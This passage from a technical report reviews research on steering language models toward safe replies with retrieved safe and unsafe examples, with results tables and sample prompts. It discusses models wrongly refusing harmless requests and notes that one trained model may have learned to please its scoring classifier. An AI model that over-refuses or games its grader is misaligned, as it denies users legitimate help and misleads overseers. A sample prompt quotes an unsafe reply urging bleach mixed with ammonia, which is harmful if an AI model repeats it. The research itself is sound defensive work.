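Their examples came from the roughly 42,000 conversations in the training portion of a dataset called ProsocialDialog. In each conversation, one person writes something unsafe and the other replies constructively, so all the examples were safe ones. The researchers chose up to ten examples for each prompt at random, with BM25, or with an encoder (which they call "dense" retrieval). They tested Meta's OPT models most thoroughly and also tried LLaMA and Vicuna.

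The hardest test was DiaSafety, a set of remarks meant to provoke unsafe replies. One asked whether Black people are genetically inferior. The 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, OPT-6.7B, began by saying no, then claimed that studying genetics had led it to that conclusion. With ten retrieved examples, it challenged the question and replied that it was wrong to think of anyone as inferior. A separate classifier judged which replies were safe:

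| Method, all with OPT-6.7B on DiaSafety | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| No examples | 57.79% |
| Instruction to be helpful and harmless | 62.14% |
| One rule of thumb from the closest example | 64.29% |
| Random examples | 68.31% |
| BM25 examples | 71.16% |
| Fine-tuning on safe replies | 74.23% |
| Ten dense examples | 77.57% |
| Director | 79.82% |

Director, the most successful method, requires extra training and uses a classifier to make toxic words less likely while the model writes. Dense retrieval came within 2.25 points of Director with no training.

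Random examples gave an improvement of 10.5 points, compared with 19.8 for dense retrieval, so much of the benefit came from showing the model any constructive replies. Choosing relevant examples added the other 9.3 points. BM25 was only slightly better than random choice for this model, and across models it had no clear advantage on DiaSafety. Meade and colleagues suggest this is because each DiaSafety test gives the search only one remark to work with. BM25 did beat random choice on ProsocialDialog, where the conversations can be longer.

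Whether Director or dense retrieval ranks higher depends on which classifier scores the replies. Two classifiers rated dense retrieval slightly above Director, by 0.8 and 3.7 points. Google's Perspective tool, which scores a reply without the remark it answers, rated Director well above dense retrieval, at 97.5% to 89.3%. Meade and colleagues suspect that Perspective wrongly flags replies that discuss the offensive remark in order to object to it.

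They also asked people to compare replies from a larger model, OPT-30B, with and without ten dense examples. Three annotators judged each of 150 conversations from each dataset. These are the shares of comparisons each version won, with ties making up the rest:

| Quality | ProsocialDialog: with examples | ProsocialDialog: without | DiaSafety: with examples | DiaSafety: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
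| Prosocial | 71.1% | 8.7% | 56.7% | 14.4% |
| Engaging | 35.3% | 45.8% | 54.2% | 26.7% |
| Coherent | 54.0% | 14.2% | 50.2% | 16.7% |

On ProsocialDialog, annotators found the model more engaging without the examples, which contradicts Meade and colleagues' conclusion that the safety gains don't worsen other qualities. But the annotators agreed with one another on this question only slightly more than chance would predict, so it is uncertain whether engagingness fell. The model with examples beat BlenderBot3-30B, a chatbot whose training had included safe replies, on all three qualities in both datasets.

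The examples made a model's replies more alike. On a measure of overlap between replies, OPT-30B scored 5.6 on ProsocialDialog without examples and 12.3 with examples found by dense retrieval. Random and BM25 examples raised the score slightly more, so close matches weren't the cause. More likely, the model picked up a common style from the constructive replies in the examples.

An experiment in the study's appendix supports that explanation. The researchers swapped the safe replies among the retrieved examples, so that a reply to one remark might appear after another. This didn't make the models' answers less safe, but shuffling all the remarks and replies together did. Meade and colleagues take this to mean that the models may need only surface patterns, such as "when someone writes something offensive, object politely". The swapped replies still came from conversations similar to the request,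 so relevance could have helped even when the pairing was wrong. But someone asking about bleach needs correct information, not a polite objection, and swapping the answers to two questions about chemicals could be dangerous.

The appendix also reports tests with smaller collections of 4,230 and 10 conversations, and even the smallest reduced toxicity substantially. When the prompt has room for ten examples, the search returns all ten for every request, so this result shows the effect of fixed examples. It is consistent with the finding that random examples provide much of the benefit. Ordinary conversations from another dataset helped less than safety examples did.

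In harmless conversations, ten examples raised OPT-6.7B's share of safe replies from 83.2% to 89.9%, and a larger OPT model's replies matched human-written ones about as well as before. But the conversations were about everyday social situations, so the test wouldn't show whether the model had started refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### How many examples to use

Safety kept improving as Meade and colleagues increased the number of examples from zero to ten. Later studies often find that the gains level off sooner. Chen and colleagues' filter, which always gets equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, had an average score on one dataset of 0.303 with no examples, 0.632 with two, 0.677 with four, 0.715 with six and 0.721 with eight. In *Delta-KNN*, performance at detecting Alzheimer's disease peaked at four examples. Safety Context Retrieval also used four, which worked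 only slightly better than two.

Han added examples until the next one would bring the total above 3,000 tokens, skipping any longer than 500, instead of using a fixed number. Each prompt got an average of 9.4 examples, drawn from 9,716 stored requests with replies by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. GPT-4 compared the answers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with those of an older OpenAI model. Llama 2 won 11.4% of the comparisons without examples, 62.9% with random ones and 78.4% with retrieved ones. As in the dialogue-safety study, random examples accounted for most of the gain. The test prompts asked for things like creative writing and brainstorming, so the results measure helpfulness rather than safety.

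A token budget prevents long examples from crowding out the conversation, but if the unsafe examples come first and are long, they may use up the budget before any safe example is included. Reserving half the budget for safe examples and half for unsafe ones avoids this.

More examples also add less when they repeat one another. *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) gives a clear case from image tasks. When the test image was blurred, nearest-neighbour search returned only other distorted copies of the same photograph. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that the value of a set of examples depends on its overall composition as well as on the quality of each one. An old technique from document search, maximal marginal relevance, deals with repetition by subtracting a penalty for similarity to examples already chosen:

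adjusted score = w × (similarity to the request) − (1 − w) × (highest similarity to any chosen example)

In the worked example, suppose w is 0.5 and the system has already chosen A. B has a similarity of 0.872 to the request and 0.864 to A, so its adjusted score is 0.5 × 0.872 − 0.5 × 0.864, or 0.004. C scores 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.60, or 0.10, so the system chooses it second. C happens to be safe, but the formula doesn't use labels, so it can't replace choosing by label. It is more useful for picking several examples within each label.

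### What order to put them in

Meade and colleagues put the most similar example first, while Han put it last, next to the request. Han didn't test this choice, but Meade and colleagues compared most similar first, most similar last and random order, and found little difference in toxicity.

By contrast, *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) cites the well-known result that, on other tasks, changing only the order of the examples can change accuracy by tens of percentage points. But order doesn't always matter outside safety either. In *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations*, shuffling eight chosen examples barely affected the results.

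The difference may arise because many of the tasks with large order effects are classification tasks, where the model chooses from a short list of labels. If the last few examples all have the same label, the model may be more likely to repeat it. Meade and colleagues' examples all showed constructive replies, so no order could favour one label over another. A prompt with safe and unsafe examples is more like a classification task, because it could end on either label. Meade and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that order won't matter for contrastive pairs.

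An operator can test the effect of example order directly. *Order Matters* (2025) separates this effect from that of the choice of examples by reordering a fixed set in one test and changing the examples under a fixed ordering rule in another. Trying every order is practical with four examples, which have 24 possible orders, but not with ten, which have more than 3.6 million. For a safety system, the most useful comparisons are probably between ending with a safe example and ending with an unsafe one, and between placing the example closest to the request first and placing it last. Until someone runs these comparisons, putting a safe example last seems prudent, since the model then starts writing right after a reply it should imitate.

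### Whether to search for every request

Meade and colleagues retrieved examples for every reply and list this as a limitation, because many conversations don't need them. The extra text takes more computation and may also do harm. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without retrieved documents and 7.9% of the time with them, even when the documents were safe. This shows that harmless text in a prompt can make answers less safe, but the figures may not apply to safety examples, because the study used reference documents, which don't show the model how to behave.

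Wang and colleagues let the model decide when to search. Their system, Adaptive Safe Context Learning, searches a document of 107 written rules in 21 categories instead of a set of examples. The model starts to reason about a request and writes a search query if its reasoning flags a possible problem. The system returns the most relevant rules, three by default, and the model reasons about whether they apply before it answers.

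They tested this on Qwen3 models in three sizes, first with instructions alone and then after training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over five sets of harmful requests and five of harmless but sensitive ones, the results were:

| Version | Safe replies to harmful requests | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No safety instruction | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| One-sentence safety reminder | 84.2% | 12.7% |
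| Optional rule search, no training | 96.6% | 22.7% |
| Optional rule search, after training | 99.0% | 4.3% |

Without training, the option to search made the model much safer but also made it refuse more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Wang and colleagues say this was still a better balance than putting three retrieved rules in every prompt, because models given rules by default tended to apply them where they didn't fit. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the advantage could come from how the prompts were worded. The always-search prompt included instructions to refuse requests that broke the rules and not to suggest alternatives, while the optional-search prompt included instructions to try to be helpful and to consider whether a suspicious request was in fact normal.

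Training removed most of the wrongful refusals. It began with about 3,400 prompts with corrected sample answers, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded safe replies and helpful answers to sensitive questions. When asked "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", the trained model looked up the rules, determined that they didn't apply and gave strategy advice. A model trained on written reasoning about safety rules refused, on the grounds that the question might be harassment.

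During reinforcement learning, the model tended to search the rules increasingly often. Wang and colleagues countered this by giving more weight to whichever behaviour was rarer among the model's attempts at the same prompt. If N of G attempts behave the same way, each gets a weight proportional to the square root of G/N. For example, if six of eight attempts search, the weights, scaled to average 1, are about 0.85 for each attempt that searches and 1.46 for each that doesn't. By the end of training, the model searched the rules about 10% less than under the standard method. They also trained a version with a small penalty for searching on sensitive requests, and it stopped searching on them altogether within 50 training steps.

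It isn't clear that searching less made the model better at judging requests. On the smallest model, the standard method led to fewer wrongful refusals than the reweighted one (4.4% against 6.0%), with almost the same safety. Reweighting did raise the score on general reasoning tests, from 76.5% to 79.1%.

The overall drop in wrongful refusals also calls for some caution. The same classifier, Qwen3Guard, supplied rewards during training and scored the final results, so the model may have learned to give answers that score well with that classifier. The harmless training prompts and one of the five tests also came from the same collection, OR-Bench. On that test, the 8-billion-parameter model's wrongful refusals fell from 15.1% before any changes to 5.2% after training, but on XSTest they rose from 3.2% to 5.6%.

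No comparable study lets a model decide when to fetch safe and unsafe examples. An operator who doesn't want to train a model to do this could use the similarity threshold instead. For example, a question about a parking fine would match nothing in a collection about household chemicals, so the system would add no examples. Both approaches can fail on a well-disguised request, which the model may not recognize as risky and which may not resemble any stored example. Searching every time and always including the closest pair makes the system more likely to find a useful example for such requests, but it also gives ordinary users slower answers and possibly more refusals.

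## Showing a safe and an unsafe example together

Once the search returns the closest safe and unsafe examples, the system has to present them so that the model imitates the safe reply and avoids the mistake in the unsafe one. An unsafe example takes up space in the prompt, and the model might copy it, so it is worth including only if it adds something the safe example can't.

### What the unsafe example adds

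In the shower-mould example, the assistant advised against mixing bleach with vinegar and suggested using one product with a window open. From this example alone, the model could learn to discourage people from mixing cleaners, but it could also learn to refuse whenever bleach is mentioned, or to end every answer with a tip about windows.

The toilet-cleaner example, where the assistant recommended adding ammonia to bleach, narrows the possible reasons a reviewer approved one reply and rejected the other. Both questions are about bleach, so the subject can't be the reason. The relevant difference is that the rejected reply has the user mixing two chemicals, while the approved reply prevents it.

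The two examples still leave some ambiguity, which the written reasons are meant to resolve. One example involves vinegar and the other ammonia, so a model could treat only ammonia as dangerous. It could also treat "no" as always the safe answer, because one reply is "no" and the other is "yes".

### Making the two examples match

The fewer differences between the safe and unsafe examples, the easier it is to see which difference determined their labels. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which tries to detect harmful behaviour from a model's internal activity, applies this rule strictly to its test pairs. The unsafe record must be unsafe for the intended reason, and the two records must match on everything else a reader could use to tell them apart. Most of the agent records it considered did not qualify, because the unsafe ones differed from every harmless one in several ways.

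Close matches are also rare in ordinary logs. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) searched 66,000 records of coding agents for pairs that worked on the same function in the same version of a program but dealt with different problems. Only about 1,000 pairs passed its filters. Those pairs were for training and unrelated to safety, but an operator who searches logs for matched safe and unsafe cases will probably also find few.

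Creating a matching example is easier than finding one. A reviewer who labels the toilet-cleaner reply unsafe can also write the reply that the user should have received. Harmless examples can be edited into unsafe ones too, as in TraceSafe, a dataset of agent records used in *Agent Safety From Within*.

A model shown edited examples may respond to signs of editing instead of the hazard. *Agent Safety From Within* checked for this with "placebo" edits, which changed a record without making it unsafe. Its detector ranked the unsafe version above the original with 98.1% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 54.4% when comparing placebo edits with originals, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It was therefore responding to the hazard. An operator could run a similar check by making a harmless change to a stored reply and seeing whether the model's answers change.

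The two examples should differ greatly in safety. *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (2025) warns that the two replies in a preference pair are often about equally safe, and that training on such pairs can teach a model harmful content. The advice seems sound for examples in a prompt too, although they aren't used for training. For instance, a reply that only leaves out the open window would make a poor unsafe example.

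A pair of replies to the same question covers only one situation, whereas the shower and toilet examples cover two. No safety study has compared these two kinds of pairs.

### A complete prompt

Here is a full prompt for the household assistant, with the text in the order the model receives it:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | You answer questions about household cleaning for the general public. Below are two past cases. A reviewer judged one reply unsafe and the other safe, and explained why. Use the reasons to work out what made the difference. Follow the approach of the safe reply and avoid the mistake in the unsafe one. The labels apply to the replies, not to the questions. If the cases have no bearing on the new question, ignore them. |
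| Case 1: label | UNSAFE REPLY. Do not give advice like this. |
| Case 1: request | "My toilet cleaner isn't strong enough. What can I add to the bleach?" |
| Case 1: reply | "Add some ammonia. The two together will shift almost anything." |
| Case 1: reason | Bleach and ammonia give off toxic chloramine vapour. The question was harmless and deserved an answer: a warning against mixing, and one product to use on its own. |
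| Case 2: label | SAFE REPLY. Follow this approach. |
| Case 2: request | "Can I use bleach and vinegar together on shower mould?" |
| Case 2: reply | "No, they release chlorine gas. Use one product, rinse the area well and keep a window open." |
| Case 2: reason | The reply names the danger and gives the user another way to do the job. |
| New question | "Which cleaning products must I never mix?" |
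| Final line | Write a safe and useful reply to the new question. |

A good answer would warn against mixing bleach with ammonia or with acids such as vinegar, and might add combinations that neither case mentions.

Each label comes before its reply so that the model, which processes text from left to right, receives the warning before the bad advice. Chen and colleagues' template for their filter at Meta also puts the unsafe examples first, but places each label after the text it describes. Nobody has compared the two layouts for safety.

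The sentence about labels applying to replies is there to prevent wrongful refusals, as is the instruction in the last line to give a reply that is both useful and safe.

### The effect as a calculation

Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a simple picture of how a pair could work. Suppose that the model might continue the prompt in either of two ways, carefully or carelessly. Each example is evidence about which kind of text the model is continuing. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance of careful behaviour divided by the chance of careless behaviour:

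new odds = old odds × P(example | careful) / P(example | careless)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the example is if the behaviour is careful than if it is careless. All the numbers below are invented.

Without examples, the chance of careful behaviour is 0.6, so the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The safe example is three times as likely under careful behaviour as otherwise, which raises the odds to 4.5. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the new chance, which is 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82.

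The effect of adding the unsafe example depends on whether the model uses its label. If it does, the ratio might be 2, because a prompt that presents bad advice as a mistake is more likely to lead to careful behaviour. If the model ignores the label, the reply about ammonia is just a sample of the assistant's usual replies. Such a reply is three times as likely under careless behaviour, so the ratio is 1/3.

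| Examples in the prompt | Odds | Chance of careful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Safe only | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 0.82 |
| Safe and unsafe, read as a warning | 4.5 × 2 = 9 | 0.90 |
| Safe and unsafe, label ignored | 4.5 × 1/3 = 1.5 | 0.60 |

In this illustration, the unsafe example adds 0.08 when the model treats it as a warning and subtracts 0.22 when the model ignores the label. Adding the example therefore helps overall only if the model treats it as a warning on more than about 73% of requests. Different numbers would change the threshold, but an operator would still have to weigh both possibilities.

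Multiplying the ratios assumes that each example is independent evidence. Two near-copies of the toilet-cleaner case would add less than the formula implies. The model may also not work this way internally, so the calculation can help us think about the risk but can't predict its size.

### The ATHENA experiment

ATHENA is the one study that steers a model with retrieved unsafe examples. Sadhu and colleagues presented it in the industry track of EMNLP 2024, a language processing conference. The models it used are now well out of date, so its percentages are mainly of historical interest.

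Sadhu and colleagues at LG Electronics stored records of agents handling 150 scenarios and kept about 30 others for testing. For each test, the system put one contrastive pair in the prompt. They compared similar pairs with random pairs and with no examples, using four models. They also tested a critic, a second model that comments on the agent's steps as it works.

The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo without the critic. The number of cases and the intervals were calculated for this report and assume 30 tests.

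| Examples in the prompt | Safety rate | Approximate safe cases out of 30 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 17 | 0.40 to 0.76 |
| Random pair | 0.50 | 15 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| One safe example | 0.62 | 19 | 0.45 to 0.79 |
| One unsafe example | 0.62 | 19 | 0.45 to 0.79 |
| Similar pair | 0.68 | 20 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

At face value, these results support the method. Similar pairs did best, either example alone helped a little, and random pairs made the agent less safe. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* gives some independent support for the last result. It changed the inputs of examples in tests of sentiment, logic and mathematics while keeping every answer correct, and found that the altered examples could lower accuracy substantially, especially in smaller models. An irrelevant pair with accurate labels might also hurt performance.

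But the differences are tiny in absolute terms. Similar pairs beat no examples by about three cases, and beat a single example by about two. The usual approximate 95% interval for a rate p measured on n cases is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.68 and n = 30, the standard error is 0.085, so two standard errors either side of 0.68 gives a range of roughly 0.51 to 0.85. That range includes the rates for no examples and for single examples, and almost reaches the rate for random pairs. Exactly 30 yes-or-no results can't produce a share of 0.68, so the real count must differ slightly from 30 or the rates must be averages.

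If the groups are treated as independent, the interval for the 0.10 gain over no examples runs from about −0.14 to 0.34, and the interval for the 0.18 gain over random pairs runs from about −0.06 to 0.42. Comparing results on the same tests case by case might narrow these intervals, but the rates alone aren't enough to do that. A study would need about 360 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.58 and 0.68.

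According to the abstract, contrastive examples and the critic "significantly" improve safety, but the rates for contrastive examples with GPT-3.5-Turbo don't show a statistically significant improvement. In some comparisons, similar pairs also did no better than random ones, and the whole case for searching a collection depends on similar pairs being better.

Sadhu and colleagues scored helpfulness separately from safety, which is essential for agents because an agent that does nothing will usually be safe. Separate scores matter even more with a critic, since an agent that stops whenever the critic objects may leave the work unfinished. The critic also requires extra model calls throughout the task. Operators should therefore compare results with and without the critic before attributing a gain to the examples.

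They also compared the automatic ratings with those of human raters. Good agreement makes it more plausible that the scores measure safety as people understand it, but it doesn't make up for the small number of cases.

No replication of ATHENA from 2025 or 2026 has come to light, though one may exist. The nearest relative is a system that Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SHE*, built to revise an agent's safety instructions after it fails. One part, called the safety memory, stores lessons from failures that earlier revisions didn't fix, setting prohibited behaviour beside allowed behaviour. Qu and colleagues tested the system on 185 tasks with an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2. They then reset one part at a time to its original state:

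| Version | Successful attacks | Unsafe behaviour without an attack | Tasks done well under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 5.5% | 19.8% | 47.6% |
| Safety memory reset | 7.7% | 26.4% | 40.7% |
| Rules reset | 6.4% | 19.8% | 47.2% |
| System prompt reset | 7.0% | 19.8% | 44.9% |
| Tool policy reset | 7.3% | 23.0% | 47.0% |

Resetting the memory hurt results the most on all three measures. This gives some support to storing failures with their boundaries. The agent also completed fewer tasks after the reset, which suggests the memory did more than make it cautious. But the reset removed both the lessons and their paired format, so a memory that listed only prohibited behaviour might have worked just as well. Qu and colleagues didn't test one.

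### Evidence from other tasks

Outside safety, the evidence for showing good and bad examples together is stronger. *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning* (Gao and Das, 2024) used pairs to teach models a preferred style. Gao and Das took cooking questions from StackExchange and general questions from Reddit, and paired the top-rated answer to each example question with the lowest-rated one. Both answers in each preference pair respond to the same question, so the question can't account for the difference in ratings.

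In their most objective test, models had to write sentences containing five given words. A sentence passed only if it had all five, and the bad examples were the models' own failed attempts.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 75.0% | 78.0% | 85.0% |
| Two good examples | 77.2% | 81.0% | 90.0% |
| One good and one bad example | 80.1% | 86.6% | 92.3% |
| The same pair, plus the model's analysis of it | 83.0% | 87.2% | 94.3% |

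The fair comparison is between the two middle rows, because both prompts contain two replies. Replacing the second good example with a bad one improved every model, by 2.3 to 5.6 percentage points. The last row adds a step of written reasoning. Gao and Das report p-values of 0.021 to 0.045 for that version against two good examples, so the difference is unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence isn't overwhelming.

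GPT-4 graded the answers to the Reddit questions on a scale up to 1. ChatGPT's average was 0.531 with no examples, 0.583 with two good examples, and 0.654 with one good and one bad example. These scores deserve less weight because GPT-4's grades correlated only moderately with human grades, at 0.58.

Gao and Das also tried replacing the low-rated human answers with answers the model had written without any examples. These worked about as well, and sometimes better. Their explanation is that people often downvote replies for being rude, and ChatGPT is hardly ever rude. The model's own answers were flat and impersonal, so they showed a fault it really had. For safety, this is a reason to take unsafe examples from the assistant's own logs rather than use shocking replies from a public dataset.

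One result fits the pessimistic row of the Bayesian calculation. When the aim was concise answers, the similarity of GPT-3's answers to the target was 0.849 with no examples, 0.887 with one good example, and 0.817 with one good and one bad example. GPT-3 seems to have partly imitated the long answer it was supposed to avoid. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both improved when given the same kind of pair, so newer models may be better at using the "good" and "bad" labels.

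Gao and Das report in a footnote that choosing examples by similarity made no significant difference compared with choosing them at random, which weakens the case for retrieval. This may be because they were teaching style. Concise answers about bread and soup look much alike, so any pair of examples will do, whereas safe advice about bleach depends on the chemicals involved.

Similarity did matter in *The Value of Being Wrong* (Zhao and Yu, 2026), a study of questions about images. Zhao and Yu ran models on a labelled collection and saved every case the models got wrong, together with the wrong answer. For each new question, their system gets a quick first answer from the model, then looks for past cases where the model wrongly gave a similar answer. It adds these cases to a prompt that already has good matches for the image. The prompt gives the correct answer to each of these cases and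 describes them as tricky, so it never includes a bad reply in full.

The results for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, were:

| Examples in the prompt | Identifying birds | General-knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.83% | 33.31% |
| Similar images only | 81.18% | 43.16% |
| Similar images and random past mistakes | 81.23% | 42.86% |
| Similar images and matched past mistakes | 82.55% | 47.80% |

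Most of the benefit came from ordinary similar examples. On the general-knowledge questions, matched mistakes added 4.64 points, while random mistakes added nothing. This resembles ATHENA's results, where similar pairs helped and random ones didn't. Because random mistakes also made the prompt longer without helping, prompt length alone can't explain the gain here.

Zhao and Yu search by the likely mistake rather than the question. A household assistant could do something similar by drafting a reply that the user doesn't see. If the draft suggests combining two products, the system could look for stored unsafe replies that gave the same advice, even if those replies answered a question about drains. This would require embeddings of the stored replies as well as the requests, and an extra model call for the draft. It would work only if the assistant repeats its mistakes. Zhao and Yu found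 that mistakes often recurred in identifying bird species, where 94.2% of wrong answers on new images repeated an exact confusion from the stored set. Only 3.0% did on open-ended questions, where the system had to match answers by meaning.

An operator may not need to collect mistakes again for every new model. When Zhao and Yu gave a model another model's mistakes, its accuracy rose or fell by no more than two points.

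Studies of training offer less direct evidence. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) trained one part of a system on correct answers to multiple-choice science questions and another on incorrect ones. Doubling the correct answers raised accuracy by less than 1%, while going from 64 incorrect answers to 128 added nearly 15%. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) studied a common way of training on preference pairs and found that the quality of the preferred replies mattered much more than that of the rejected ones. These findings are compatible because the first concerns the number of incorrect answers and the second concerns the quality of each reply. For someone building a collection of examples, they suggest putting more effort into writing the safe replies and taking the unsafe ones from real failures.

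### Using unsafe examples outside the main prompt

An operator who worries that the model will copy bad replies can still use them to search for good ones. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025) finds wrong examples similar to a new question, then uses them to find more correct examples to show the model. In the cleaning case, the unsafe toilet-cleaner example could lead to a safe reply about toilet cleaners that a search using only the original question would have missed. The model would see only the safe reply.

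Unsafe examples can also help to choose between finished replies. Song, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *ICDPO*, have the model write several candidates with good examples in its prompt, and then score each one. The basic score is:

S = log [π(y | d, x) / π(y | x)]

Here x is the request, y is a candidate reply, d is the set of examples, and π measures how readily the model would produce y. A high score means that the examples made the reply more likely. A second version compares good examples, d⁺, with bad ones, d⁻:

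Ŝ = log [π(y | d⁺, x) / π(y | d⁻, x)]

This score resembles the logarithm of a likelihood ratio from the Bayesian calculation. It is high for replies that fit the safe examples much better than the unsafe ones. But Song and colleagues calculate π by adding the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, so the score compares the average token probability under the two prompts.

With invented values for π, the scores for the cleaning question might look like this:

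| Candidate reply | π with safe examples | π with unsafe examples | Ŝ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the dangerous combinations | 0.40 | 0.20 | log 2 = 0.69 |
| Declines to discuss chemicals | 0.45 | 0.36 | log 1.25 = 0.22 |
| Says any household products are safe to mix | 0.15 | 0.30 | log 0.5 = −0.69 |

If the system used only the first column, it would choose the refusal. With Ŝ, it chooses the useful list instead. The refusal was nearly as likely with the unsafe examples, so its likelihood is weak evidence that it is safe.

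Song and colleagues used two examples and three candidates per request, with three 7-billion-parameter models that had no assistant training. They tested requests from a dataset of human preferences and had a separate model score the replies for harmlessness. The scale is arbitrary, but for reference, Llama 2's chat version scored 106. These are the results with Ŝ:

| Source and choice of examples | LLaMA | Llama 2 | Mistral |
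|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset, random | 24.0 | 42.5 | 32.8 |
| Original dataset, retrieved | 22.5 | 31.5 | 25.2 |
| Rewritten by Llama 2 chat, random | 68.7 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| Rewritten by Llama 2 chat, retrieved | 90.5 | 101.1 | 101.7 |

Retrieval helped all three models when the examples were good and hurt all three when they weren't. Song and colleagues think the score stops working if the preferred replies aren't good enough and the rejected ones aren't bad enough, and that closer matches add to the confusion. An operator with a mediocre collection of examples could therefore make a model's answers worse by retrieving closer matches.

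The unsafe examples contributed less to safety than the formula might suggest. When the rewritten examples were chosen at random, switching from S to Ŝ changed harmlessness by −0.02 for LLaMA, +0.97 for Llama 2 and −2.03 for Mistral, while helpfulness rose by 5.86, 1.87 and 6.74, respectively. Most of the improvement in harmlessness had already come from good examples and from choosing among several replies.

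Scoring also takes more computation than putting a pair in the prompt. With three candidates, the model generates three replies and evaluates each under two prompts. The operator also needs access to the probabilities the model assigns to a given text, which some commercial services don't provide. Song and colleagues couldn't get them from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

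## Adding reasoning to the examples

Each example in the pairs shown so far has a sentence or two explaining why a reviewer approved or rejected the reply. A fuller explanation can lay out the steps from request to reply, which the model can then apply to requests that differ from the stored ones.

### What a useful reason contains

Suppose someone wrote to the household assistant, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I put in its water bowl to make it sick?" The stored reply is, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The assistant was right to decline, but the example doesn't show what ruled the request out. It could have been the dog, the neighbour or the water bowl. A reviewer could rewrite the example like this:

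| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Request | "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I put in its water bowl to make it sick?" |
| Facts | The user wants to make a neighbour's dog ill because it barks at night. |
| Possible harm | The dog could suffer or die, and another animal or a child could drink the water. |
| Legitimate need | The user needs the barking to stop. |
| Deciding feature | The user says the aim is to make the dog sick. Someone who asks which cleaners are dangerous to dogs, and states no such aim, should get a full answer. |
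| Reply | "I can't help with making the dog ill. Try keeping a diary of the barking and showing it to your neighbour. If that doesn't work, your council may be able to investigate the noise." |

The facts should come only from what the user wrote, because a reason that includes guesses about motives may teach the model to guess too. Naming the legitimate need makes the new reply more useful than the old one. The deciding feature matters most, and adding what would have changed the answer also helps, as in the second sentence of that row.

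Each example here puts the reason before the reply to show the model that order, because reasoning can affect the model's reply only if the model writes it first. In the previous section's prompt, the reason came after the reply and explained the label, which suits a model that answers straight away.

This layout is a practical suggestion. ATHENA's stored cases include an evaluator's feedback, which contains some of the same information, but none of the studies discussed here tests which parts of a reason make answers safer.

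### Asking the model to compare cases

The prompt also has to make the model use the reason. Suppose the search returns the dog example for a new question about a cat:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Before you reply, compare the new request with the past case. State the facts without guessing at motives. Say whether the deciding feature of the past case is present. If it is absent, say what the user needs and whether anything else could cause harm. Then write a reply that follows from your comparison. |
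| Past case | The dog example, with all its parts |
| New request | "The cat next door keeps digging up my seedlings. What can I put down to stop it?" |

A good comparison would note that this user wants to keep an animal away and doesn't mention making it sick. It would add that some home remedies, such as mothballs, are poisonous to cats. The reply could then recommend netting or a motion-activated sprinkler and warn against mothballs.

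With the original bare refusal, the prompt would contain a complaint about a neighbour's animal followed by an apology, and the model might well apologise again. Writing the comparison as well as the reply makes each answer slower and more expensive. The operator can hide the comparison from the user and keep it in a log.

### Whether models follow the logic or the form

If the model learned from the logic of the examples, bad logic should make its answers much worse. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, using school mathematics problems and Bamboogle, a set of 125 factual questions that each require several steps. They rewrote the reasoning in every example so that it no longer led to the answer, but kept the correct answer at the end.

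One example asks how many chocolates remain if Leah has 32, her sister has 42 and they eat 35. The valid reasoning adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version works out that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39. These are the results for an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-002:

| Examples in the prompt | Mathematics: correct answers | Bamboogle: score out of 100 |
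|---|---|---|
| Answers without reasoning | 15.4% | 20.6 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5% | 45.2 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% | 39.4 |
| Reasoning in the wrong order | 23.1% | 33.8 |
| Reasoning about something else | 11.0% | 23.9 |

Examples with invalid reasoning still gave most of the benefit. Keeping the steps relevant and in order mattered much more than making them valid. When the model's answer was right, its own reasoning was usually sound. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to reason during its original training, and that the examples mainly showed it what form its output should take.

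They go too far in concluding that valid and invalid reasoning probably don't differ systematically. On 196 of the 800 mathematics questions, only one of the two prompts led to a correct answer. The prompt with valid reasoning was right on 134 of these and the one with invalid reasoning on 62, a split that would be extremely unlikely if the prompts worked equally well.

Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tried labelling the bad reasoning as bad. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four fixed examples, each with a correct explanation and a wrong one. Software made the wrong explanations by shuffling the numbers or names in the correct ones. In one example, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the wrong explanation begins by claiming that he writes each friend 624 pages a week. Accuracy rose on all seven datasets:

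| Dataset | Answers only | Correct explanations | Correct and wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 27.4% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| AQuA (arithmetic) | 29.5% | 53.5% | 57.5% |
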